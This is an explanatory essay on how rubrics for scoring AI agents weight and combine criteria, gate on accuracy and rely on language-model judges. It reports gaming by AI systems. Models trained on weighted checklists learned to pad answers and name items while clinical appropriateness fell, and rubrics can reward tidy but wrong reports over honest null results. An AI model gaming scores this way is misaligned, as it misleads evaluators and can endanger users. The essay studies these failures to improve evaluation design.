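Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dean who gives equal weight to a professor's publications, teaching and administrative work. They measure each component's influence by its squared correlation with the total. If publications have a variance of 7, the others have a variance of 1, and none are correlated, the result is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. (The paper misprints the smaller figure as 0.016.) The dean then standardises all three, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, so publications get 0.23 and the others 0.66 each. Publications therefore have about a third as much influence as teaching, although the formula weights them equally.

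Combining correlated measurements can amount to "double counting", in the words of *Chapter 6 Weights*, a guide to weighting an index of 27 indicators. In an agent rubric, detail and traceability could overlap this way, because an agent that writes a long log of its work may earn marks for both. The overlap isn't always a fault, because careful agents may be both more accurate and more honest, and a designer may want to reward each quality in full.

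The three reports in the running example have these effective weights:

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Integrity | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Detail | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Optimality | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Each of the three reports has the same mark for detail as for optimality, so the two act as one criterion, and each has an effective weight more than twice its nominal weight. Integrity and efficiency have negative effective weights because the agent with no result got full marks on both but ranked last. A better mark on either still raises an agent's own score, but in this group better marks on them are associated with a lower rank.

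Accuracy has the largest effective weight, yet the wrong report still ranks first. An effective weight describes the whole group, and much of the variation here comes from the large gap between the agent with no result and the other two. The effective weight therefore doesn't show which criterion decides between the top two.

Because effective weights can be negative, Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure a component's influence by the share of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. This share can't be negative, and it also captures nonlinear relationships. In most of the cases they studied, correlations between components meant that no set of nonnegative nominal weights adding up to 1 could give each component its intended influence.

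The number of items in a rubric can also act as a hidden weight. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 tasks from real user sessions, many of them office work and coding. One part of the score is the share of fixed checks that the agent's output passes, and all checks within a task count equally. Across the benchmark, 38% of the checks test only whether an expected output exists. If a designer splits one requirement into three checks, that requirement counts three times as much as one with a single check, even though the written weights are the same.

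### How benchmarks choose and test their weights

In *DuMateBench*, the checks make up 30% of the final score, and a language model's marks for output quality make up the other 70%. Niu and colleagues give no reason for this split and do not test another, but they publish both parts, so readers can test other splits themselves.

Tsymbalov and colleagues fixed their weights before comparing the workflows, and gave performance the largest weight because it was their priority. They tested this choice by rerunning the agents with 14 other sets of weights. The agents see their reward after each step, but it does not train the underlying model. The outcome measure was end-to-end quality, which scores predictions on hidden data. A trivial baseline scores 0, a reference model scores 1, and a run with no final result counts as 0.

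Swapping the weights for performance and code, so that code counted for 0.55 and performance for 0.30, changed average quality by only 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.049). This is weak evidence that the original weights were right. A reward based entirely on code left average quality at 0.521, the same as with the original weights, which suggests that the reward had little influence on the agents. Training the agents on the reward could have a much larger effect. Each set of weights was tested in only 120 runs, all with one language model, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

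The order of two workflows changed after the swap. With the original weights, the flexible workflow, in which the agent chooses its next step, had an average quality of 0.606 and the fixed sequence had 0.576. With the swapped weights, the fixed sequence had 0.648 and the flexible workflow had 0.596. Each average came from only 30 runs, and neither workflow's change was clearly different from zero, so chance could explain the reversal. Tsymbalov and colleagues therefore do not claim that the ranking of workflows holds under all weights.

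They also recalculated the reward for 3,360 existing runs to show how the weights change the score when the agents' behaviour stays the same. Within each task, they measured the rank correlation between the reward earned along the way and final quality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.176 with the original weights, 0.134 after the swap, 0.239 when only performance counted and 0.050 when only code did. The weights therefore affected how well the reward tracked quality, although the correlation was weak throughout. Under both the original and the swapped weights, agents told to maximise the reward earned more of it along the way but produced worse final results.

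Sun and Peng wrote down their weights after running an early version of their experiment on three materials. The weights strongly affected the ranking on that small set, where the model answering from memory and the full search agent each came first in about 45% of the many combinations they tried. In the final experiment, with 18 materials, the full agent came first in all 1,771 possible combinations in steps of 5 percentage points.

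### When new weights can change the order

The full agent always won because it had the highest average on all four parts of the score. If one agent is at least as good as another on every criterion, no set of non-negative weights can put the other ahead. If each agent leads on at least one criterion, either can be put ahead by placing all the weight on a criterion where it leads.

Second place in Sun and Peng's comparison does depend on the weights. The version that reads abstracts from one search beats the version that answers from memory by 0.207 on correctness, 0.361 on the most confident answer and 0.387 on citations, but trails by 0.310 on detail. With the published weights, it leads by 0.128 overall. If the weight on detail rose from 25% to more than about 47%, with the others shrinking in proportion, the version that answers from memory would move ahead. A physicist who needs exact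 details to start a calculation might reasonably choose such weights.

In *DuMateBench*, changing the split between checks and quality would reverse some rankings but not others. The agent DuMate leads on both parts with three of the four language models, so it would rank first with those models under any split. With the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode passes slightly more checks than DuMate but scores lower on quality, and it would overtake DuMate only if checks made up more than 85% of the score. Further down, Claude Code leads OpenCode by 0.805 to 0.802, but a split of 40/60 instead of 30/70 would reverse them, so their order is not a reliable basis for choosing between them.

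In the running example, a little more weight on accuracy would put the correct report first, but no change in weights can put the report that honestly states no result above the tidy but wrong one. These two reports tie on accuracy, integrity and efficiency, and the tidy one scores higher on detail and optimality. Reweighting can at most produce a tie, by setting the weights on detail and optimality to zero. To rank the honest report higher, the rubric would have to score something different, for example by deducting points for false conclusions.

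### What a sensitivity analysis can show

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a ranking under different assumptions to show which positions depend on a debatable choice. The weights are only one such choice. In *A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings*, Luzzati and Gucciardi compare the sustainability of EU countries using different combinations of scales, weights and rules for combining scores. They build the ranking from all the results instead of a single index.

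Other choices can matter more than the weights. After reading the agents' answers, Sun and Peng changed several scoring rules, for example to stop penalising some claims about a material under conditions the answer key did not cover. The three versions stayed in the same order, but the single search's lead over memory grew from 0.038 to 0.128. Changing the language model had a larger effect. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5, answering from memory scored 0.805 and the single search 0.710, although that difference was within the uncertainty. The full agent still had the highest average, at 0.831, but its lead over memory was no longer clear.

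A lead can be uncertain even if it holds under every set of weights. In the main experiment, the full agent beat memory on detail by only 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.137 to 0.138. If nearly all the weight went to detail, the full agent would still come first on average, but a different set of materials could easily reverse the result.

A ranking can be stable and statistically clear and still measure the wrong thing. If detail, integrity and optimality all reward long reports, an agent that writes at length may lead on all three, and changing their weights won't reveal the problem because all three criteria share it. DuMate leads under most weights, but that lead may still partly reflect the choice of tasks, all of which come from sessions on DuMate's own platform.

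Finding such a flaw requires evidence from outside the score. Sun and Peng have not yet tested whether their total agrees with human judgement, but they plan to have a person rank a sample of the answers without seeing the scores.

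## How the marks are combined, and when good marks can buy back a wrong answer

A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that high marks on some criteria can make up for a low mark on another. This does little harm when the criteria are partly interchangeable, as time and money often are. It is a problem when one criterion is a precondition for the rest, because a false result is still false when it is fully detailed and perfectly recorded. Other ways of combining marks can limit or prevent compensation.

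### From sums to gates

In a weighted sum, a gain of 0.1 counts the same whether the mark rises from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the marks instead, after raising each one to the power of its weight:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

A zero on any criterion with a positive weight makes the whole score zero. Above zero, the score depends on relative changes in a mark, so doubling a mark from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the score by the same factor as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8.

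The weighted harmonic mean is stricter about low marks:

H = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

The geometric mean is zero if any mark is zero, and the harmonic mean is treated as zero in that case. Suppose accuracy and detail have equal weights, and an agent scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for detail. A small gain in accuracy raises a weighted sum by the same amount as an equal gain in detail. It raises the geometric mean by about four times as much, and the harmonic mean by about sixteen times as much.

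The minimum is simply the lowest mark:

M = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

It has no weights, and an agent can raise it only by improving its worst criterion.

A gate on accuracy with threshold t leaves the composite score S alone when accuracy is high enough and otherwise replaces it with zero:

S(gated) = S if s₁ ≥ t, and 0 if s₁ < t

Once a report has passed the gate, compensation works as before.

When the criteria have yes-or-no answers, a designer can sort them into groups in which all must hold. Let qᵢ be 1 if the report meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. Each group k gets a mark gₖ, and its weight Wₖ is the total weight of its criteria:

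gₖ = the product of qᵢ over all criteria in group k

R = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

A report that meets three of the four criteria in a group gets no marks for that group. Marks from other groups can still make up for the loss, because the groups' marks are added in a weighted sum.

Criteria ranked by importance need no weights. The judge compares two reports on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if the reports tie. If accuracy ranks above detail, even a tiny difference in accuracy outweighs any difference in detail.

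The table applies several of these rules to the three agents in the running example. It also includes a version of the tidy report that a lenient judge scores 0.25 for accuracy, perhaps because the agent found some of the marked regions.

| Combining rule | Correct but untidy | Tidy but wrong | Tidy, with 0.25 for accuracy | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.635 | 0.65 | 0.738 | 0.35 |
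| Weighted geometric mean | 0.573 | 0 | 0.616 | 0 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.517 | 0 | 0.488 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum with accuracy gate at 0.5 | 0.635 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with integrity gate at 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.738 | 0.35 |

With the geometric mean, the correct report wins by a wide margin if the tidy report gets zero for accuracy, but the tidy report wins again if it gets 0.25. The tidy report overtakes the correct one at an accuracy mark of about 0.20 with the geometric mean, 0.27 with the harmonic mean and 0.30 with the minimum. These rules therefore work only if the judge gives a wrong conclusion a mark close to zero, since a few points for effort can put the tidy report back in first place.

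The two means, the minimum and the accuracy gate also give zero to both an agent with no result and an agent with a false one. This removes the 0.30 that the weighted sum gives for writing up a wrong answer in full, but an agent still has no reason to admit that it has found nothing.

The integrity gate makes the ranking worse. The correct agent has an integrity mark of 0.6 because it left some of its runs out of the log by mistake, so its score drops to zero. The tidy agent still scores 0.65, and even the agent with no result now ranks above the correct one. The correct agent trails the tidy one by 0.65, up from 0.015 under the plain sum.

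Invented data make a report worthless, which is a reason to put a gate on integrity, but the integrity mark in this rubric also falls when an honest agent keeps poor records. A gate on invented data alone would have let both agents through, and a second gate on accuracy would then have stopped the report with the wrong answer.

### A balanced agent that no weights can choose

Suppose training could produce three policies, or ways of working, with these marks for accuracy and integrity:

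- (1, 0): the answers are right, but nobody can trace them.
- (0, 1): the records are perfect, but the answers are wrong.
- (0.45, 0.45): the agent does moderately well on both.

If accuracy has weight w and integrity has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w and 1 − w for the two one-sided policies and 0.45 for the balanced policy. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never comes first. It does come first under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, because each of the other two policies has a zero on one criterion, which makes its combined score zero.

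A balanced policy with marks of (0.55, 0.55) would win under a weighted sum only if w lay between 0.45 and 0.55. If the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the two extremes on a chart of the marks, no weights can put it first. A designer who wants moderate marks on both criteria would then have to change the rule for combining the marks.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator combines the marks before or after averaging across reports. An agent could follow the (1, 0) policy on half its tasks and the (0, 1) policy on the rest. Both of its average marks would be 0.5, and so would their geometric mean, which is higher than the balanced agent's score even though none of its reports is both right and traceable. If the evaluator instead takes the geometric mean for each report and then averages the results, this agent scores zero.

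### How benchmarks limit compensation

In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu mark a few rubric items in each task as core, meaning that a report that fails them is wrong. A run that misses full credit on any core item scores zero, however well it does on the rest. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gives readings about 30% too low because a one-microlitre transfer delivers only about 70% of the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer at that volume, so the run scored zero.

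Passing also requires evidence from the agent's own experiments. Wan and Zhu took 33 tasks in which the agent does not start with the decisive data, and cut the experiment budget to zero. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them. Their scoring therefore does not let a tidy record make up for a wrong answer or a lucky guess make up for missing evidence.

*DISCERN* limits how far good scores can make up for a bad one, but only within each area of life science. Huang and colleagues score each agent in eight areas on preparing data, analysing them and proposing hypotheses. They take the geometric mean of the three scores in each area, then a plain average across the areas. One agent, GLM-5.3, scored 3.5 out of 100 for analysis in experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even with perfect scores for the other two kinds of work, its geometric mean in that area would be about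 33, compared with about 68 for a plain average.

GLM-5.3 still has an overall score of 70.5, because the CRISPR area is only one of eight. Its average in the other seven must be at least 76. The overall score is useful for a broad comparison, but it could badly mislead a laboratory choosing an agent to analyse CRISPR experiments.

Averaging can also hide a failure before the strict rule applies. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, test whether agents stop or change course when the evidence requires it. The 97 tasks simulate quality-improvement projects in industry, in which later analyses depend on earlier checks. If a gauge turns out to be unreliable, for example, an agent should not go on to draw conclusions from its readings. The score for a task is

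R = H × (1 − U) × I

H is the harmonic mean of four marks, which measure how many of the required methods the agent used, how many of its methods belonged in the project, how accurate its numbers were, and how often it chose the right route. U measures the misuse of statistical methods on a scale from 0 to 1. I is a gate that equals 0 if the agent accesses data that the task withholds and 1 otherwise.

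Despite this strict formula, the top-ranked of 13 agents scored 0.662 while choosing correctly at only 23% of the points where it should have stopped or changed course, compared with 82% of the points where it should have continued. The route mark pools both kinds of decision. Continuing is right at 248 of the benchmark's decision points and wrong at 52, so an agent that always continued would be right 83% of the time.

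By a rough calculation, one missed stop can lower the score only slightly. Suppose a project has six required analyses and three decisions, close to the benchmark's averages. If an agent ignores one warning and runs one forbidden analysis but does everything else right, its four marks are 1, 6/7, 1 and 2/3. Their harmonic mean is 0.86, before any deduction for misuse.

The same insensitivity appears in the published results. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping was allowed, the top agent's accuracy at the stopping points rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy at the other points fell from 82% to 67%. The agent's score rose only from 0.662 to 0.717.

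A simple test of any scoring formula is to mark an ideal solution and an agent that does nothing. In *DMAIC-Bench* they score 1.000 and 0.000. The invented rubric would fail this test, because an agent that does no work and honestly reports no result gets 0.35. However, as Peng and colleagues point out, the test would miss a mistaken rule that appears in both the reference solutions and the scoring program.

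### Putting cost second

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe a method for building benchmarks and use it to create 300 tasks in business planning. The agent works in real business software and arranges purchases and production to fill customers' orders. These are not scientific tasks, but the scoring shows how to reward efficiency without letting it make up for failure. With each mark out of 100, the reward is

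R = 0.25c if the plan breaks any constraint

R = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if it satisfies all of them

Here c is the share of constraints, such as deadlines and stock limits, that the plan satisfies. The mark o measures how close the plan comes to the best one possible, and h measures record-keeping. A plan that breaks one of 80 constraints scores 24.7, whatever its o and h, while a plan that satisfies all 80 scores at least 25. An invalid plan can therefore earn partial credit, but it can never outscore a valid one.

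Cost is the main objective in 183 of the tasks. In another 93 it comes second to a different objective, such as using few suppliers. If p is the mark for that main objective and s is the mark for cost, then

o = 90 + 0.1s if p = 100

o = 0.9p if p < 100

Suppose the best plan uses four suppliers. An agent that uses five gets 61 for p and 55 for o even if its plan costs as little as possible, while an agent that uses four gets at least 90 however much it spends. Cost is only a tie-breaker here, unlike the smaller parts of the score in *ADAPT for Science*, which can make up for a worse solution.

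Applying this rule requires knowing when the main objective has reached its best possible value. Rana and Ivanov have a program that calculates the best plan for each task, but a laboratory searching for a new alloy does not know how good the best alloy is. The laboratory could instead set a target and count cost only after an agent has reached it. The target would then work like a gate, and agents would have no reason to go beyond it unless the score also rewarded further improvement.

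Rana and Ivanov add two gates that set the reward to zero, because some tasks would otherwise reward doing nothing. For example, when a supplier cancels, the agent has to repair the plan with as few changes as possible. An agent that changes nothing makes the fewest changes, so a gate sets the reward to zero if the plan is still broken. With these gates, an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks.

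A gate can also give its criterion far more influence than its written weight. Constraints have a weight of 25%, but agents satisfied all of them in only 25.9% of attempts. Those valid plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for o, so most of the difference between agents came from whether they passed the gate.

### What training on a weighted sum did to medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that compensation can change a model's behaviour. It reports experiments on health questions, where one decision often matters more than everything else in the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. Each training question came with a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a language model judged which criteria each answer met. The reward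 was the weighted sum of these yes-or-no marks.

They then tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of health questions with detailed marking criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, similar to those in the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training. One of these criteria is that the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. A language model marked both, and it agreed with physicians' judgements almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

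Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the smaller model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case.

Two language models also compared the answers without seeing any rubric. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, one chose the untrained model's answers in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%, so the decline does not depend only on the choice of clinicians' criteria.

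The likely reason is that a weighted sum gives the same points for meeting a criterion whether it is easy or hard. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. The reminder is far easier to learn, so training can raise the reward faster by adding more such advice.

### Testing a reward before training

The researchers found this incentive without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in specific ways and measured how the reward changed. The table shows the changes, in points out of 100, for the weighted sum, for the same criteria in groups where every criterion must hold, and for ProRubric, the paper's own method, which also rewrites each group.

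| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rephrasing changes the reward by about one point, so changes of that size may be noise. Under the weighted sum, dropping the most important recommendation lowers the reward by no more than that, while merely naming a checklist item raises it by 7.3 points. If the two effects add up, an answer that does both gains a net 6.4 points.

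Grouping removes the marks for naming an item, but it does not make the key advice worth more marks. This may be because many groups already score zero for some other reason, so deleting the advice does not lower their marks.

The same test would be easy to run on a rubric for scientific agents. A designer could take a good report and delete a control experiment, reverse the conclusion or add a page of standard background, then check that the score moves in the right direction.

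### How grouping changes the incentive

ProRubric sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause naming faults that fail the whole group. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups. The group on emergencies fails if the answer presents the situation as not urgent.

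The effect of grouping on the incentive follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and assume that the criteria are independent. The expected reward then rises with pᵢ at the rate

(Wₖ / total weight) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in group k

Suppose four equally weighted criteria share a quarter of the total weight. In a plain sum, the expected score rises at a rate of 0.25/4 = 0.0625 per unit increase in the probability of meeting any one of them. If the answer must instead meet all four to earn any of that weight, the rate for one criterion depends on the other three. When the answer meets each of those independently with probability 0.3, the rate is 0.25 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.007, so improving the fourth adds almost nothing. When that probability is 0.9, the rate is 0.25 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.18, nearly three times that of the plain sum. Grouping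 therefore rewards improvement on one criterion most when the answer is likely to meet the others.

Training with ProRubric gave scores of 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, both higher than with the weighted sum. But the untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness, so ProRubric recovered only 38% of the loss. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave an appropriateness score of 34.9. Having the judge read the whole checklist and assign a single mark gave 36.7, almost the same as ProRubric.

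Part of the remaining loss may come from letting points in one group make up for points lost in another. In the car accident example, the emergency group is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it but satisfies the other three groups still gets 75% of the reward. Adding material can therefore raise the reward, and the model trained with ProRubric still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

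### Other explanations for the decline

Length alone does not explain the result. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. A judge from another company ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order, so the result was not peculiar to one judge. However, a judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded a fall of only 8.2 points instead of 28.1, so an evaluator that resembles the training judge can evidently understate the damage.

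To improve the weights, the researchers also tripled those of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and deducted points for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. However, this was only one set of weights, and not an extreme one. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the checklist, so if all the weights had started equal, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight to only about 38%.

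A penalty for moving away from the untrained model's behaviour restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers from the same collection of data worked much better. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage matched ProRubric's. The data were therefore not the cause of the drop in appropriateness. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

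The combining rule explains only part of the result. When the researchers added one criterion to each checklist, for an answer that addresses the question, stays on topic and suits the person, the appropriateness score under the weighted sum rose by 8.2 points to 34.2. ProRubric alone raised it by 10.8 points, and using both brought it to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the clinicians' criteria. Still, the gain shows that the harm done by a missing criterion can be mistaken for the effect of a bad formula.

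### Weaker results in science

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers science questions, with a separate model and a different measure of appropriateness. The judge checked whether each answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unnecessary material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. Training on a weighted sum lowered this score by 11.2 points in science and 28.9 in medicine, but raised it by 16.0 in writing tasks.

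In science, changing only the combining rule recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The science checklists were shorter and already required substantial work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. Naming an item without discussing it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. Even so, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points.

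The science answers became longer and less focused, but there is little sign that they became wrong. On a set of research questions, most of the decline came from unneeded material, and a slightly larger share of answers dealt with the main request first. One judge preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while another preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of the comparisons with a clear winner. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, the average score rose from 41.1 to 44.7, though it varied widely between seeds.

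None of these models ran experiments. The medical results are good evidence that models can learn in training to make up for failing a crucial criterion by meeting easier ones. They don't show whether a scientific agent would also learn to report more false results, which probably depends on how easy the other criteria are to meet.

### What strict rules cost

The most obvious drawback of scoring every failed run as zero is the loss of partial credit. In one altered version of a *TwinLab-Bench* task, Opus 5.5 earned 6.5 of 10 points but did not pass, and a zero makes that run look the same as one that achieved nothing. A correct report can also fail if the agent did too little to verify it. Such strict scoring is sensible if the aim is to find agents whose conclusions people can use without further checks, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know which of two failing agents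 is closer to success.

Strict rules can also leave too few successes to compare models. In *DISCERN*, only 0.6% of attempts to propose hypotheses earned a perfect score. If Huang and colleagues had counted only perfect attempts, nearly every model would have scored zero on this task. The eight ranked models' actual averages range from 51.0 to 72.8.

In training, a model can stop learning if too few of its answers succeed. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares eight answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. Suppose a checklist has 25 independent criteria and the model meets each with probability 0.9. The chance that one answer meets all of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, and all eight answers fail 55% of the time. If the probability is 0.8, all eight fail 97% of the time.

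When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, all eight answers in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

All-or-nothing marks may not be necessary. A version of ProRubric that gave each group of related criteria one of four marks, from 0 to 3, scored 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version. Judging related criteria together seems to have mattered more than refusing partial credit.

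A strict rule also makes each decision by the judge more important. Wrongly failing an item with 10% of the weight removes a tenth of the marks in a weighted sum, but reduces the score to zero if the item is core under a strict rule. Suppose a task has four core items and the judge wrongly fails each with probability 0.03. If these errors are independent, about 11% of the runs that deserve to pass will score zero.

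Wan and Zhu guard against the opposite error by rechecking twice every core item that received full credit, and withdrawing the credit if either recheck fails. If a judge passes a wrong item 10% of the time, three independent checks reduce this to 0.1%. But with the 3% error rate above, the extra checks also raise the share of deserving runs that score zero from 11% to 31%. In practice a model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

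Their measurements suggest that such reversals are uncommon but do occur. They had the same judge mark 36 runs three times each, and two runs, each with a core item on the borderline of full credit, switched between zero and a positive score. When two models judged another 20 runs, they disagreed on whether one of the runs had passed. With 52 tasks in the benchmark, a single reversal can change an agent's average by up to 1.9 points. That is enough to reorder GPT-6.1-sol, Opus 5.5 at medium effort and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 31.7, 30.9 and 30.7.

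## How the judge decides that a criterion is met, and where it errs

Every combining rule starts from a judge's marks. In many recent benchmarks the judge is a language model, because experts cannot read thousands of reports. Its verdict depends on the evidence it can open, the instructions it follows and how strictly it reads each criterion.

### From the answer to the verdict

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, uses one of the simplest procedures. It has 60 public research problems, each with a 10-point rubric written by a scientist in the field. The judge, GPT-5, receives the problem, the answer and the rubric. It goes through the rubric item by item, explains its reasoning and returns the total score. An answer succeeds if it scores at least 7.

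In one problem, about a polymer that could conduct electricity, an answer earns a point for explaining that a flat backbone lets charge move both along each chain and between neighbouring chains. Suppose an answer mentions only movement along the chain and has 6.5 points from the other items. It fails if a strict judge gives nothing for this item, but passes with 7.5 if a lenient judge gives the full point.

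Wang and colleagues tell the judge to use the rubric alone. Even if it thinks an answer is correct and the rubric is wrong, it must "treat the rubric as the gold standard". This makes marks more consistent and the judge less likely to be persuaded by a wrong answer, but any mistake in the rubric affects the score. To prevent such mistakes, at least two other experts review each problem. A rubric can also become outdated, as Sun and Peng's answer key for Ba₂YReO₆ did. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a judge that knew of the newer result would have to ignore it.

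For a theoretical problem, the judge may need to read only the answer, but if an agent says it ran an experiment, the judge also needs to see the records. Brueckner and colleagues give their judges the user's request, the final answer, a list of every tool call and error, and read-only access to the output files. The judges opened an average of four files per assessment. In 47.9% of runs the agent left no files, which a judge who saw only the answer could easily miss.

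These judges have no answer key. They score each of eight qualities from 0 to 10, using written descriptions of what 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 mean. For scientific accuracy, 8 means sound work with small imprecisions that don't change the conclusions, 5 means plausible work with unchecked assumptions, and 3 means material errors such as the wrong method. The judges may credit only what the agent delivered, so a plan for an analysis doesn't count as an analysis. They also check whether numbers in the answer appear in the results files.

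Because these judges must rely on their own knowledge of the science, their marks depend more on which judge gives them. The three judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order, but their average scores for the same runs ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. They differed most on scientific accuracy, the mark that matters most, where two judges were typically 1.47 points apart, compared with 0.59 on communication.

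*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge the agent's workflow and outputs, but not the environment in which the agent worked. Some criteria leave little room for interpretation, such as one in a catalyst task that requires a ratio to be within 0.1% of the reference value. It is harder to decide whether the agent compared five competing explanations fairly. Zhang and colleagues say that future work could validate the grader further.

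*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each agent's work before marking it. The agents reproduce published experiments, mostly with scientific simulation software, and submit all their code with one script that runs it. The evaluators delete any results the agent generated, put the code in a fresh copy of the environment, disconnect the network and run the script. Only files from this rerun count as evidence.

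Programs check details such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances. A language model judges the criteria that need interpretation, using a hidden rubric and reference results from an expert's own run. The agent's report may point to evidence but cannot replace a missing file. If a file is missing, the agent loses marks only on the criteria that depend on it. Wu and colleagues also test the marking system on deliberately damaged submissions to see whether it withholds marks in the right places.

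### Checking the judge against experts

To validate a judge, researchers usually ask people to mark a sample of the same work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) does this for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. The judge agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions. Each run involved about 18 decisions, so they disagreed on an average of 1.7 per run. The judge and the people each passed 11.8% of runs, though not necessarily the same ones.

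Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between judges and experts was between 0.77 and 0.84 on three measures, within the range for pairs of experts. The evidence in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) is weaker. Its judge compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with 68% of individual expert verdicts (95% interval 54% to 80%), where guessing would give about 50%.

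A judge can agree well with experts on average and still be weak on the most important criterion. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several language models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. Soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other, and it was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

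How closely a judge must agree with human markers depends on how the score is used. Wang and colleagues ask problem writers to keep the difference between human and model marking within half a point overall. That error is small in an average, but it can still turn a score of 6.5 into a pass. No human scored any of the *K-Bench* runs, so nobody knows whether scientists would set the same threshold for acceptable work as the judges did.

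### Random and systematic errors

Random errors shrink when an evaluator averages over many runs. If a judge's score for each run is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the average of n runs has a standard deviation of 10/√n, or 1 point over 100 runs. But a judge that adds 2 points to every run still adds 2 points to the average. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the judge's score for a run differed from the human score by an average of 8.4 points, but its scores were only 1.9 points higher on average than the human scores, so most of the disagreement cancelled out.

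A constant error does little harm to a ranking, because it moves every agent by the same amount. It also has little effect on training methods that compare several attempts at the same task. The dangerous errors are those that depend on something the agent can change. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion of weight w with probability a for a plain answer, and with probability b for an answer that mentions the right topic. Mentioning the topic then raises the expected score by

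w × (b − a)

If a and b are equal, the agent gains nothing by mentioning the topic, even if the judge is often wrong. If a is 0.1, b is 0.6 and the weight is 0.15, mentioning the topic raises the score by 0.075 on average. Averaging over thousands of attempts makes a benchmark more precise, but in training it also makes such a gain easier for the agent to find.

Random errors can still mislead an evaluator who keeps only the best attempt. If eight attempts are equally good and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average.

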